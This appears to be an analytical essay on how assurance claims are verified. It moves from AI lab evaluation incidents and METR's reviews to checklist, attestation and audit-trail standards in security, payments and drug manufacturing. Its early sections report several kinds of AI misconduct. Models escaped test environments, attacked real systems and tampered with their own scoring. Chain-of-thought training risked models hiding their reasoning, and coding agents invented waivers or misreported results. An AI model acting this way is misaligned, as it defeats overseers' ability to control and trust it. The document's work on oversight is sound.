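Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, a claim that also needed checking. In September, Anthropic reported that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts so it could disclose the incidents quickly, and that the search had missed some of the transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR. The missing transcripts included a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated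 from January, three months before the earliest case in the July account.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for a closer look. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. It is much stronger evidence than the July review because it didn't require deciding in advance which runs could have had a connection, though it still depends on Claude's judgement of the transcripts it received.

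Anthropic also withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, citing what the models wrote in their reasoning. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own words. Its researchers had restarted the model Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the environment was real. This hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had treated an AI system's account of itself as a finding, as a developer does when accepting a coding agent's closing message without opening the log.

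#### The new rule

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, sets out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Cyber evaluations should run without internet access by default, and testers should verify the configuration before each one. Before the real runs, testers should have the model try to escape the test environment, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since a model with no legitimate way to finish is more likely to look elsewhere. Anthropic adopted the same practices internally.

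One of the practices is for testers to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access". An instruction stays valid even if somebody leaves a connection open, which would make the old wording false. The change doesn't close the connection, but a model that finds one open can no longer use a false statement from its testers to explain it away.

The rule on verification is a clear improvement, but it does not specify who verifies or what record they keep. A tester could still read the configuration file, tick "verified" and miss a second route to the internet.

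METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, from November, treats this investigation as separate from the report METR published that month. On 23 November, the list of evaluations on METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* still had no report on the incidents. Until METR publishes one, nearly everything known about them comes from Anthropic, including the account of the misunderstanding that Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) relayed in July.

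### Training on text that developers meant to leave alone

A second disclosure in the August post concerns a safeguard that outsiders would find even harder to check. Advanced models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. Developers read this text, often with the help of other AI systems, for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. If training rewards or penalises the text, a model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning, so Anthropic tries to keep chains of thought out of training.

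Anthropic found that "a fraction of runs" had accidentally trained on the chain of thought because of several misconfigurations in its training systems. A fraction could mean 1% or a third, so readers can't easily judge how far to discount earlier conclusions drawn from reading the models' reasoning. The company had a policy against this and, as far as anyone knows, its staff believed they were following it. An engineer asked whether Anthropic trained on chains of thought would presumably have answered "no" in good faith.

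The same post describes what went wrong with Anthropic's review of training environments. An environment is a task together with a program that scores the model's attempts. Some scoring programs are easy to fool, and a model trained on them learns to cheat. Anthropic had automated monitors to flag such environments and people to rule on each flag, but by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

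In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from broken tasks to scoring that a model could exploit. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and recertified before it could go back into training.

Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Such mistakes are to be expected when flags pile up and each one takes time to review, especially if many of them really are false alarms. A wrongly cleared environment then looks the same in the records as one that never had a problem. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

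To see what flawed environments could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real ones that were open to cheating. In simulated exercises, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and tampered with its own scoring. It misbehaved less before this training. This shows that wrongly dismissing flags can matter, at least when many flawed environments get through, but training on 80 chosen for their flaws is a much stronger test than training on a few that slipped through. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the Irregular incidents, and its September assessment found no single root cause.

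Anthropic's earlier system cards had mentioned milder forms of related behaviour. One model had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and another had searched a computer's running processes for users' passwords. But Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release gave no warning of anything as severe as the 2026 incidents. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the permitted scope, though it has since added one. "Alignment assessment completed" would still have been a true answer for each of those models.

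### Assurances that METR took from OpenAI

An outside evaluator with access only to a finished model can't see how the developer trained it. So for its August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI what it called an assurance checklist. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading.

Some of METR's confidence in its GPT-5 evaluation came from its own work. It had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating. The rest depended on what OpenAI told it about the capabilities it expected, the pressures in training, the best ways to get good performance out of the model, and what the model had access to.

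Three months later, METR received the same kinds of assurance for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a summary of them. It had not independently verified any of the statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. However, readers can infer from METR's account of its own tests which statements it could at least partly test.

| OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | What METR's own tests could add |
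|---|---|
| Nobody artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | Something: scores fitted the trend, and the model's reasoning gave no sign of deliberate underperformance |
| OpenAI had shared any techniques or tools known to improve performance drastically | A little: METR tried two other kinds of agent software, and both did worse |
| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Almost nothing: METR could read the reasoning but not inspect the training |
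| OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results | Nothing |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | Nothing |

METR called its own evidence against deliberate underperformance weak, and wrote that it was less confident than it would like to be.

Of OpenAI's assurances, the one about training pressure is put in doubt by Anthropic's later disclosure. Anthropic had also meant to keep such pressure out of training, but found that misconfigurations had let it in. A developer can therefore give this assurance honestly and be wrong, though the disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI's was false. The assurance's value depends on whether somebody searched the training records or answered from the intended design, and it isn't clear from METR's published summary which OpenAI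 did.

METR also relied on this assurance in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, where it gave the fact that OpenAI had not trained against the chain of thought as one reason to think OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies. If OpenAI had done such training somewhere, the absence of worrying reasoning would be less reassuring. METR warned that future models might have learned to evade detection, and that ruling this out would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluations before release don't normally provide.

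### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Developers have begun to give evaluators more access, and the phrase "independently reviewed" now covers arrangements with little in common.

To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the model, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of the evaluation. There was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

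Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single document, the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument, but they can't find a misconfigured training system that the company's own staff haven't noticed.

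The most extensive review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came in November and examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigation lasted 11 weeks, according to the Indian Express. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

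| Review | What METR worked from | Anthropic's or OpenAI's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its reasoning and OpenAI's answers | Approval required; could block some conclusions |
| Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | One internal document | Veto and redaction; used neither |
| Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | High-level access over 11 weeks | Redaction; removed most of the key evidence |

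The November review rests on far more evidence than the October one, but its readers see a smaller share of it. They have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR takes no payment for this work. Even with deep access, METR still relied on some of Anthropic's own figures. It used Anthropic's version of a benchmark index to estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and its figures for staff productivity came partly from informal polls.

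Gujarat's plants used to choose and pay their pollution auditors. AI developers don't pay METR, but they decide which evaluators get access and on what terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The company's criteria for evaluators include holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially. The announced changes don't include assigning evaluators at random, as Gujarat's reform did with auditors, and this would be hard to arrange with so few qualified evaluators.

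Access during a review also doesn't cover what the developer does afterwards. OpenAI told METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, that it had fixed the flaws they found in its internal monitoring system. Neither had verified the fixes when Soni and Mehraj reported on the exercise in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Stating an assurance level, which grades how much access and checking support a conclusion, would help readers tell these cases apart.

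### An approval reported to OpenAI's board

A statement about safety approval can also mislead people inside a company. In 2022 OpenAI's directors heard that a safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, the model the company was about to release, when the safety board had approved only one. This account comes from *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and The New Yorker covered the episode again in 2026. Both are journalists' reconstructions, and the false statement could have had any of the three causes in the first section. Somebody might have counted a pending approval as given, repeated what a colleague said, or known the statement was false.

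Directors can check a claimed approval more easily than METR could check OpenAI's assurances about training. A small group grants an approval on a particular date, so there should be a record that a director can ask to see. A real waiver should leave a record too, so the waivers that coding agents invented could be checked in the same way. A director who hears "the safety board approved it" and doesn't ask for the record is relying on an approval they haven't verified.

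### What companies have promised and what the law requires

After a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, policies that set out how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. How informative a company's later claim to have followed its framework is depends on what the framework requires.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Checks by people independent of the safety decisions were among the weakest areas. Seven of the companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

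Most of these gaps are not technically hard to close. Auditing, for example, is an old profession and doesn't need new AI research. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%.

Stelling and colleagues graded only published commitments, and a company may audit its safety work without having promised to, or promise an audit and not do it. The criteria come from a proposal whose lead author was also one of the graders, and a company might reasonably dispute the comparison with a nuclear plant. The grades also describe the documents as they stood in 2025. These limits matter less for the wording the paper quotes. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can truthfully report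 that it kept its promise whether or not it paused.

That vagueness has legal consequences, because lawmakers have built on the frameworks. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. Negligence is enough, so a provider that took a shortcut can be fined even if it didn't intend to mislead.

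California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers the models they use internally. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they comply with the framework. The fine for making such statements or breaching the framework is up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a breach, and the more loosely a company words its promises, the harder a breach will be to prove.

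California's ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer relied on a testing partner's word, as Anthropic did, and published a false claim that all its cyber evaluations had run offline, it would probably have acted in good faith, so the case would depend on whether it was reasonable not to test the connection. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that it was. Since then, Anthropic's published rule has been to verify the configuration before every evaluation, so that argument would be harder to make.

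Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Anthropic, the signatories' pledges include partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge with any of the three arrangements METR has worked under, including the one in which METR read a single document.

Whether the fines deter anybody depends on the chance of discovery, as in the inspection game. If outsiders have a 5% chance of exposing a false statement about an evaluation, a $1 million fine costs the developer $50,000 on average, probably much less than it would lose by delaying a major release for a week. Lost trust could hurt the developer far more than the fine, but also only if somebody finds out. The Irregular case shows how uncertain discovery is, since the transcripts were in Anthropic's own records from January and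 nobody looked until another company had an accident.

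## Checklist answers that record what was done

A developer's statement that "all cyber evaluations ran offline" is of little use to outsiders, because they can't tell which machines it covers or when and how anyone checked them. Standards bodies in computer security, payments and health care have addressed parts of this problem. Some give each meaning of "no" or "N/A" its own code, and others require the signer to state a reason, a method or what the signature means.

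### Separate codes for separate outcomes

Security teams often use scanning software to check a computer's settings against a list of rules, such as a minimum password length. XCCDF (Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format) is a standard format for those rules and the results. Waltermire, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) specified version 1.2. An XCCDF scanner can return results other than pass or fail. The main codes are listed below.

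| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | The computer meets the rule |
| Fail | The computer does not meet the rule |
| Not applicable | The rule does not apply to this computer |
| Not selected | Whoever set up the scan left the rule out |
| Not checked | The rule has no automatic check, or the scanner can't run the kind it has |
| Error | Something went wrong during the check |
| Unknown | The scanner could not establish a result |

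On the invented form, an engineer whose connection test crashed would have to answer "yes", "no" or N/A, all of which would mislead the manager, whereas a scanner would return "error".

The meaning of a code still depends on how each tool uses it. Broadcom's *Compliance scanner ruleset results explained*, a vendor help page, illustrates "unknown" with a scanner that can't interpret the output of its own checking engine. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner* uses "unknown" for cases where the scanner can't find the setting it was supposed to examine. A reader would follow up on these differently, because unreadable output is a fault in the scanner, while a missing setting might be a fault in the computer.

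The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) applies the same idea to human assessors in PCI DSS, its security standard for organisations that handle payment cards. The council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Report on Compliance Template* offers four findings and specifies what the assessor must write for each.

| Finding | When to use it | What the assessor must describe |
|---|---|---|
| In place | The assessor did the expected testing, and the organisation meets every part of the requirement | How the testing and evidence show this |
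| Not applicable | The requirement does not apply to the organisation | The testing that confirmed this, and its results |
| Not tested | The assessment left the requirement out, without considering whether it applies | Why it was left out |
| Not in place | The organisation doesn't fully meet the requirement, is still working on it, or needs more testing to find out | How the testing and evidence show this |

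Under these rules, an assessor must confirm that a requirement doesn't apply before marking it N/A. For the rules on wireless networks, this means establishing by testing that the card systems contain no wireless equipment and that none connects to them. "Not tested" records only that the assessor followed an instruction to leave something out, so the assessor doesn't need to form an opinion.

"Not in place" covers both known failures and checks that have no result yet, which XCCDF would separate. Combining them is inconvenient for whoever has to fix the problem, but it is fairly safe because neither counts as a pass.

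Two other rules are less safe. PCI SSC told assessors to mark new requirements as "not applicable" until the date they became compulsory, which for many was 31 March 2025. An N/A from before then could mean either that the requirement didn't apply or that it wasn't compulsory yet. The overall verdict can also hide untested items. Under PCI SSC's *Self-Assessment Questionnaire D for Merchants and Attestation of Compliance* (2024), a merchant can declare itself "Compliant" if every requirement it assessed is in place or not applicable, even if it assessed only one of the standard's twelve main requirements. The form marks such an assessment as "Partial" and excludes the untested items from the claim, but a customer who hears only "compliant" will miss this. A sister standard for systems that authenticate online card payments is stricter, because its assessors can't report "Compliant" if anything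 is untested, according to PCI SSC's *Can a PCI 3DS Assessment result in a finding of "Compliant"*.

### An answer that the payment industry took back

When PCI SSC released version 4.0 of PCI DSS in March 2022, it added the finding "In Place with Remediation". This covered requirements that an organisation had failed to meet at some point but was meeting by the end of the assessment. Goodspeed (2022), in *Changes to PCI DSS v4.0 Reporting*, explained that the aim was to help organisations see which areas needed improvement from year to year.

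PCI SSC removed the option within nine months, citing industry feedback. According to usd's *PCI DSS 4.0* (2022), a notice from an assessment firm, members of two of the council's advisory groups worried that the option could give the false impression that compliance varied in quality. The worry is understandable, because a bank comparing two merchants might penalise the one whose assessor had been more candid. But only one of the merchants had met the requirement all along, and the removed option was the only finding that recorded this difference.

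PCI SSC (2023) replaced the option with a worksheet for "items noted for improvement". Assessors had to complete it, but it was only for the assessor and the organisation to use, so the bank would not normally see it. In March 2024 the council dropped the worksheet too. PCI SSC's *Items Noted for Improvement (INFI) Worksheet Discontinued* attributes this to unspecified "business challenges" and to people using the worksheet in ways the council hadn't intended. Assessors now verify that the organisation has corrected a lapse and has processes to prevent another, then use their judgement to choose between "in place" and "not in place".

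An extra answer can therefore fail even if it is clear. Organisations will resist an answer that makes them look worse than a competitor, especially if they pay the assessor, as Gujarat's plants once did. A company that adds "passed after repair" to its change-control form should decide beforehand that nobody will be worse off for choosing it.

### Reasons for N/A

Health-record standards divide up missing values more finely than either of these. HL7, the organisation behind many of the standards for exchanging medical records, has a list of "null flavors" in its version 3 standards. A blank in the allergy field could carry one of these codes:

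- not asked;
- asked but unknown, for example because the patient didn't know;
- temporarily unavailable, because the answer is expected later;
- masked, because somebody has withheld it for privacy or security;
- not applicable.

A nurse who finds "not asked" can ask the patient, while one who finds "asked but unknown" has to try a relative or an old chart. "No known allergy" differs from both because it answers the question. With codes like these, the Gondar researchers would have known which of their 69 missing allergy answers were dangerous. But the list also includes "no information", which gives no reason for the missing answer, and a hurried user can always choose it.

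Software suppliers use VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statements to report whether a known flaw affects their product. Most programs contain components written by other people. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, customers want to know whether every program containing it is at risk, and often it isn't. A VEX statement gives one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A supplier who declares a product "not affected" must also say why, either in free text or by choosing a standard justification:

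- the component isn't in the product;
- the component is there, but without the vulnerable code;
- the product never runs the vulnerable code;
- an attacker can't control the vulnerable code;
- protections built into the product already block the attack.

A customer can see from the justification what to check, though it isn't proof. Anyone with a list of the product's components can test the first reason in minutes, but testing the fourth could take an expert days, so a cautious customer might accept it only from a supplier with a good record. Like Codd's A-mark, "under investigation" means that an answer is still due.

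Reasons lose this value when one sentence covers every item. The PCI questionnaire requires an explanation for each requirement marked N/A, and its example is that a merchant never stores card data electronically. A copy on the Nebraska State Treasurer's website also has a row labelled "All N/A", which attributes every N/A to the payment service provider's own assessment. The row looks like a later addition to the standard form. Its explanation may well be true, but it doesn't show whether anybody considered each requirement. It also conflicts with the advice to assessors, which is normally to record a provider's work as "in place" after reading the contract and confirming that the provider's own assessment covers that work.

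### How hard somebody looked

A "yes" can be based on different kinds of work. NIST, the US standards institute, names three in SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing security and privacy controls. Assessors can examine (study documents, settings or activities), interview (talk to the people involved) or test (run something and compare the actual result with the expected one).

NIST also grades each method's depth and coverage as basic, focused or comprehensive. Depth is how closely the assessor looks. In a basic test, the assessor assumes no knowledge of how the system works inside, and in a comprehensive one, the assessor uses detailed knowledge of it. Coverage is how much the assessor looks at, from a representative sample up to a larger one that also includes the most important items. "Test, basic depth, comprehensive coverage" would describe an engineer who ran one simple connection attempt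 from nearly every machine. "Examine, comprehensive depth, basic coverage" would describe a colleague who studied the full network settings of a few. Both could have ticked "yes", but their checks would miss different faults.

The PCI questionnaire has a similar list of methods, in which merchants examine, observe or interview. "Examine" covers both policy documents and audit logs, so a merchant could give the same answer after reading a network policy or last night's connection log, although only the log shows what the machine did. A form should therefore record what the person examined as well as the method.

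### What a signature covers

The US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, applies to records such as a drug factory's batch documents. An electronic signature must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship, review or approval. The rule also requires each signature to be linked to its record, so that nobody can copy the signature onto another document. A reader of a batch record can then tell who wrote an entry and who approved it, but the rule doesn't define what an approver must do before signing. At Lockheed Martin's satellite plant, two people signed without looking at the bolts, even though the procedure defined all three signatures in detail.

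The developers of the Linux operating system use a different tag for each kind of act. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, and its tags stay in the project's permanent history. The project's contributor guide defines each tag.

| Tag | What the named person vouches for |
|---|---|
| Signed-off-by | They have the right to submit the code under the project's licence |
| Acked-by | They have at least looked at the patch and accept it, though perhaps only the part that concerns them |
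| Reviewed-by | They did a technical review, the author dealt with their concerns, and they know of no remaining problem that should stop it |
| Tested-by | They tested the patch successfully in some environment |

A maintainer deciding on a patch can see that three people have accepted it and nobody has tested it. Three signatures marked "approved" on an ordinary change form would hide this. The guide also tells authors to remove the review and test tags if a patch has changed substantially since they were given, so a test of the second version isn't counted as a test of the fifth. The tags still only record what people say they did. "Tested-by" doesn't specify what the test was, and "some environment" could be a single laptop.

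### The US government's attestation form

In 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to use only software whose producers could attest to secure development practices. OMB and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, then created a common form for producers, the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (CISA, 2024), which agencies had to collect for critical software from June 2024. Higgins and Bradley (2024) sent the form to Department of Commerce staff in *Interim Procedures for the Collection of Secure Software Development Attestations*.

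The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed a statement that "to the best of my knowledge" the company "presently makes consistent use of" a list of practices. These included separating and protecting the environments where staff build the software, requiring more than a password to enter them, tracking where components came from, and checking for security flaws before each release.

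The form had none of the divisions described above. One signature covered every practice, with no box to answer "no" to any one of them and no space for the method or evidence behind each. Some practices came with qualifiers, such as "good-faith effort" and "to the greatest extent feasible", that made a false answer hard to prove. A company could sign once for everything it made. The signature also bound the company for future versions of a product until the company gave notice that its practices had changed, so a signature from 2024 could cover code written later.

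A producer could instead leave the form unsigned and attach a report from an approved outside assessor. The report would have contained far more information than a signature, but it cost more, and producers had little reason to choose it when a signature was enough. A deliberately false statement could be a crime, but a chief executive who believed a colleague's assurance would not have broken that law.

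On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form, but each now decides what assurance it needs. A former Biden administration official told CyberScoop that the withdrawal was the first major step backwards on cybersecurity policy they had seen from the Trump administration.

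"Unproven" seems fair, because evidence that producers who signed wrote safer software is hard to find. But Vought cites no evidence that the form failed, or that agencies' own rules will do better. The requirement had also applied to critical software for less than 20 months. One option he lists is more promising than a signature: an agency can require producers by contract to supply a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, on request. The agency can check that list against the software it receives, which it can't do with a chief executive's belief about company practice.

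### The internet item as a full record

The record below combines several of these ideas. It shows how the engineer might fill in the invented form's item, "The test environment has no internet access: yes", under a better design.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Programs on the test machine cannot reach the internet |
| Answer | Pass (the other choices are fail, test did not finish, not tested, not applicable and waived) |
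| Method | Test. Ran a script on the machine that tried 12 outside addresses, by name and by number. Ran the same script on an office computer for comparison |
| Object and version | Machine T7, system image 3.2, firewall rules version 118 |
| Time | 14 October, 09:12 to 09:15; evaluation due to start at 10:00 |
| Observed result | All 12 attempts failed on T7; all 12 succeeded on the office computer |
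| Evidence pointer | Log file T7-1014-0912 |
| Signer and meaning | Name of the engineer: "I ran this test and read its output" |
| Valid until | The evaluation ends, or somebody changes the machine or the firewall |

The comparison with an office computer guards against a false result that even a careful tester could get. If the script is broken, or the 12 outside addresses happen to be down, every attempt from the test machine fails, just as it would if the machine were isolated. A successful connection from the office computer rules out both problems. The expiry line is there because a colleague could open the firewall the day after the test.

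The record also makes gaps easier to see. The item now explicitly covers outgoing connections, so an engineer who had tested only incoming ones would notice the mismatch. A security specialist can also assess the method, which a tick doesn't describe, and might object that 12 addresses aren't enough or that the script didn't try a route through the software-update server. The record could still be false, because an engineer can invent a log file's name as easily as tick a box, and nobody would notice unless they tried to open the file.

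### Who may grant an N/A or a waiver

Different people should usually decide N/As and waivers, because an N/A depends on whether the item applies, while a waiver requires the authority to accept a risk.

Under PCI DSS, the assessor decides whether a requirement applies, but only after testing it. PCI SSC's *What is the role of compliance-accepting entities and assessors* adds that the payment brands and banks that receive the reports can direct an assessor to leave a requirement out. The assessor must then mark it "not tested", even if everyone is sure it doesn't matter.

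For the federal software form, the decision was made at a much higher level. If a producer couldn't attest, Commerce staff first had to look for another product. If there was none, they could ask for a waiver, which the department's chief information officer reviewed and the director of OMB decided after consulting the national security adviser. The purchase stayed on hold in the meantime, and a refusal cancelled it. This kept the decision away from the office that wanted the software, but it also made an honest "we can't attest to this" far more trouble for the buyer than a careless signature, which let the purchase go ahead at once.

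A company needs something between these two. For the internet item, the engineer could propose N/A only on the stated ground that the exercise involves no machine, and a security lead would confirm this from the description of the test. Only a named senior person who isn't responsible for the evaluation's deadline could grant a waiver, which would be in writing, give a reason and cover only that run. That person should have a deputy, because a team that can't reach them at seven in the evening will be tempted to tick "yes".

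### What longer records cost

Suppose a tick takes ten seconds and a full record takes four minutes. Writing full records for all 60 items on a form would take four hours instead of ten minutes, and tired engineers would start copying entries. If they wrote full records only for the six items where a false "yes" could do serious harm and ticked the rest, the form would take about 33 minutes.

The payment industry has tried a longer report template. *PCI DSS 4.0*, a blog post by the security firm GuidePoint Security, puts the blank template for version 4.0 at 492 pages, up from 191 for the previous version. Much of the growth came from a new option that lets organisations meet requirements in their own way. Assessors complained that the template took too long to complete and required the same information more than once, and PCI SSC reformatted it for version 4.0.1.

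The version 4.0 template also told assessors not to copy responses from previous assessments or from one test to another. That rule is difficult to apply because an unchanged control may deserve the same description as last year. Requiring text also leads to filler, as the poor justifications on the EMNLP forms showed. A changed detail, such as a new time or log file, is better evidence of fresh work than new wording and takes less effort to write.

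Most of these designs have not been tested in outcome studies. There are good reasons to expect them to help, and experiments support a few of their features, such as separate boxes for "yes" and "no". But there is little or no published evidence that null codes make nurses ask more questions, that VEX justifications are usually true, or that a "Tested-by" tag makes Linux patches less likely to cause failures. Comparing tagged with untagged patches wouldn't show whether the tag helps, since developers probably test risky patches more.

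A company could run its own trial by randomly assigning changes to the old form or to full records on the critical items. Someone who does not know which form the engineer used could then re-test a sample from each group, and the company could count the false passes.

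## Audit trails that tie an answer to the work

When an engineer names a log file as evidence, the manager can open it, but even a real file may prove little. The engineer could have edited it, copied it from another machine, or kept the one run that passed and deleted four that failed. An audit trail removes these doubts only if it shows who ran the check, on what, when and with what result, and whether anyone changed the record later.

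### What the trail has to contain

Drug factories have long worked under rules of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration explains how it interprets them in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). CGMP, or current good manufacturing practice, is the minimum standard a factory must meet. The document is guidance, so "should" in it means only a recommendation, but many of its points restate binding regulations.

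It defines an audit trail as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped record that lets a reader reconstruct how another record was created, changed or deleted. The table applies its main expectations to the invented connection test on machine T7.

| Question | What the FDA looks for | In the connection test |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Each action traceable to one person | The engineer's own login |
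| What? | Enough context to reconstruct the activity; "23" means nothing without "mg" | The script, its settings and the 12 addresses |
| When? | A record made at the time of the work | A time for each attempt, set by the computer |
| Which version? | Identifiers for the instrument and the material | T7, system image 3.2, firewall rules 118 |
| Raw output? | The original data or a true copy, including failed and aborted runs | The full response to every attempt |
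| Later edits? | No change without a record of the change | The old entry, the new one, and who changed it and why |

Small lapses can undermine an audit trail. If five engineers share one login, the log shows that somebody ran the test but not who. The FDA accepts shared accounts for viewing data, but not for a second person's review, because a specific person must be accountable for that review too. It also advises giving permission to alter files and settings to people who aren't responsible for the records' content. If the engineer administers the log server, anyone relying on the log has to trust that the engineer hasn't altered it.

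Raw output matters because a summary can leave out important information. The FDA gives the example of a laboratory instrument's printout that doesn't show the full spectrum and may therefore omit a contaminant. The coding agent that reported "All clean" made a similar mistake when it filtered its tool's output.

Failed runs have to stay in the record because people can repeat a test until it passes, which the FDA calls testing into compliance. Suppose a test wrongly passes a connected machine 10% of the time, independently on each run. An engineer who runs it up to ten times has a 65% chance of getting a pass. If the record keeps only the last run, that pass looks like any other. The FDA lets a laboratory exclude a result for a sound scientific reason, but the original result must stay in the batch record with the investigation that justified excluding it.

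The same idea works on paper, where a factory can issue numbered blank forms and count them afterwards. If it issues 50 and 49 come back, somebody has to explain the missing one. Staff also keep spoiled forms, with a written reason for replacing them.

The FDA expects whoever reviews a record to review its audit trail as well, much as a reviewer of a paper record would look at the crossings-out. That review can also be falsely signed. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists problems the FDA had cited in warning letters to drug makers since 2014, including audit trails disabled at the time of an inspection, discarded results, work recorded as done that nobody had done, and batch records signed by people who hadn't performed the review. The letters show that a legal duty to keep and read an audit trail isn't enough to make people do it, but they don't show how common these problems are, because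 they went only to companies that inspectors had caught.

### A release that waits for the test record

Software teams can automate this step with a program that blocks the release of any change that has no test record. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework for doing this with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the hash. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can verify.

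Suppose an engineer has changed the program that sets firewall rules on test machines, and the release form includes the item "All tests passed: yes / no". With in-toto, the release could go as follows.

1. The project owner writes and signs a plan, called a layout. It lists the steps, whose key must sign each one, and which results are acceptable.
2. The engineer submits the change, and the code repository stores it as a specific version.
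3. A test server that the engineer doesn't control fetches that version and runs the tests.
4. The server signs a record with the hashes of the files it tested, the output, and a return code, which is zero if the tests passed.
5. A build server turns the same files into a finished package and signs its own record.
6. Before release, a program compares the records with the layout. If a step is missing, the wrong key signed it, the return code isn't zero or the hashes don't match from one step to the next, the release stops.

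Nobody needs to answer the item on the form any more. If the engineer changes a single line after step 3, the hashes no longer match and the tests have to run again. The software does the equivalent of removing outdated "Tested-by" tags, which Linux contributors are supposed to do by hand. The in-toto project also has a standard format for test results, which lists the tests that passed, failed or gave a warning as well as the overall verdict.

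The comparison has to be automatic. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe an attack in which users who tried to download the Linux Mint operating system got a doctored copy. Every package in that copy had a valid signature, but the download didn't match the hash published on the website. Checking the hash would have revealed the tampering, but no step required anybody to do it.

Torres-Arias and colleagues estimate that their three deployments of in-toto could have addressed between 83% and 100% of the past attacks they examined. The estimate is the designers' own, made with hindsight, and it concerns attackers rather than hurried coworkers.

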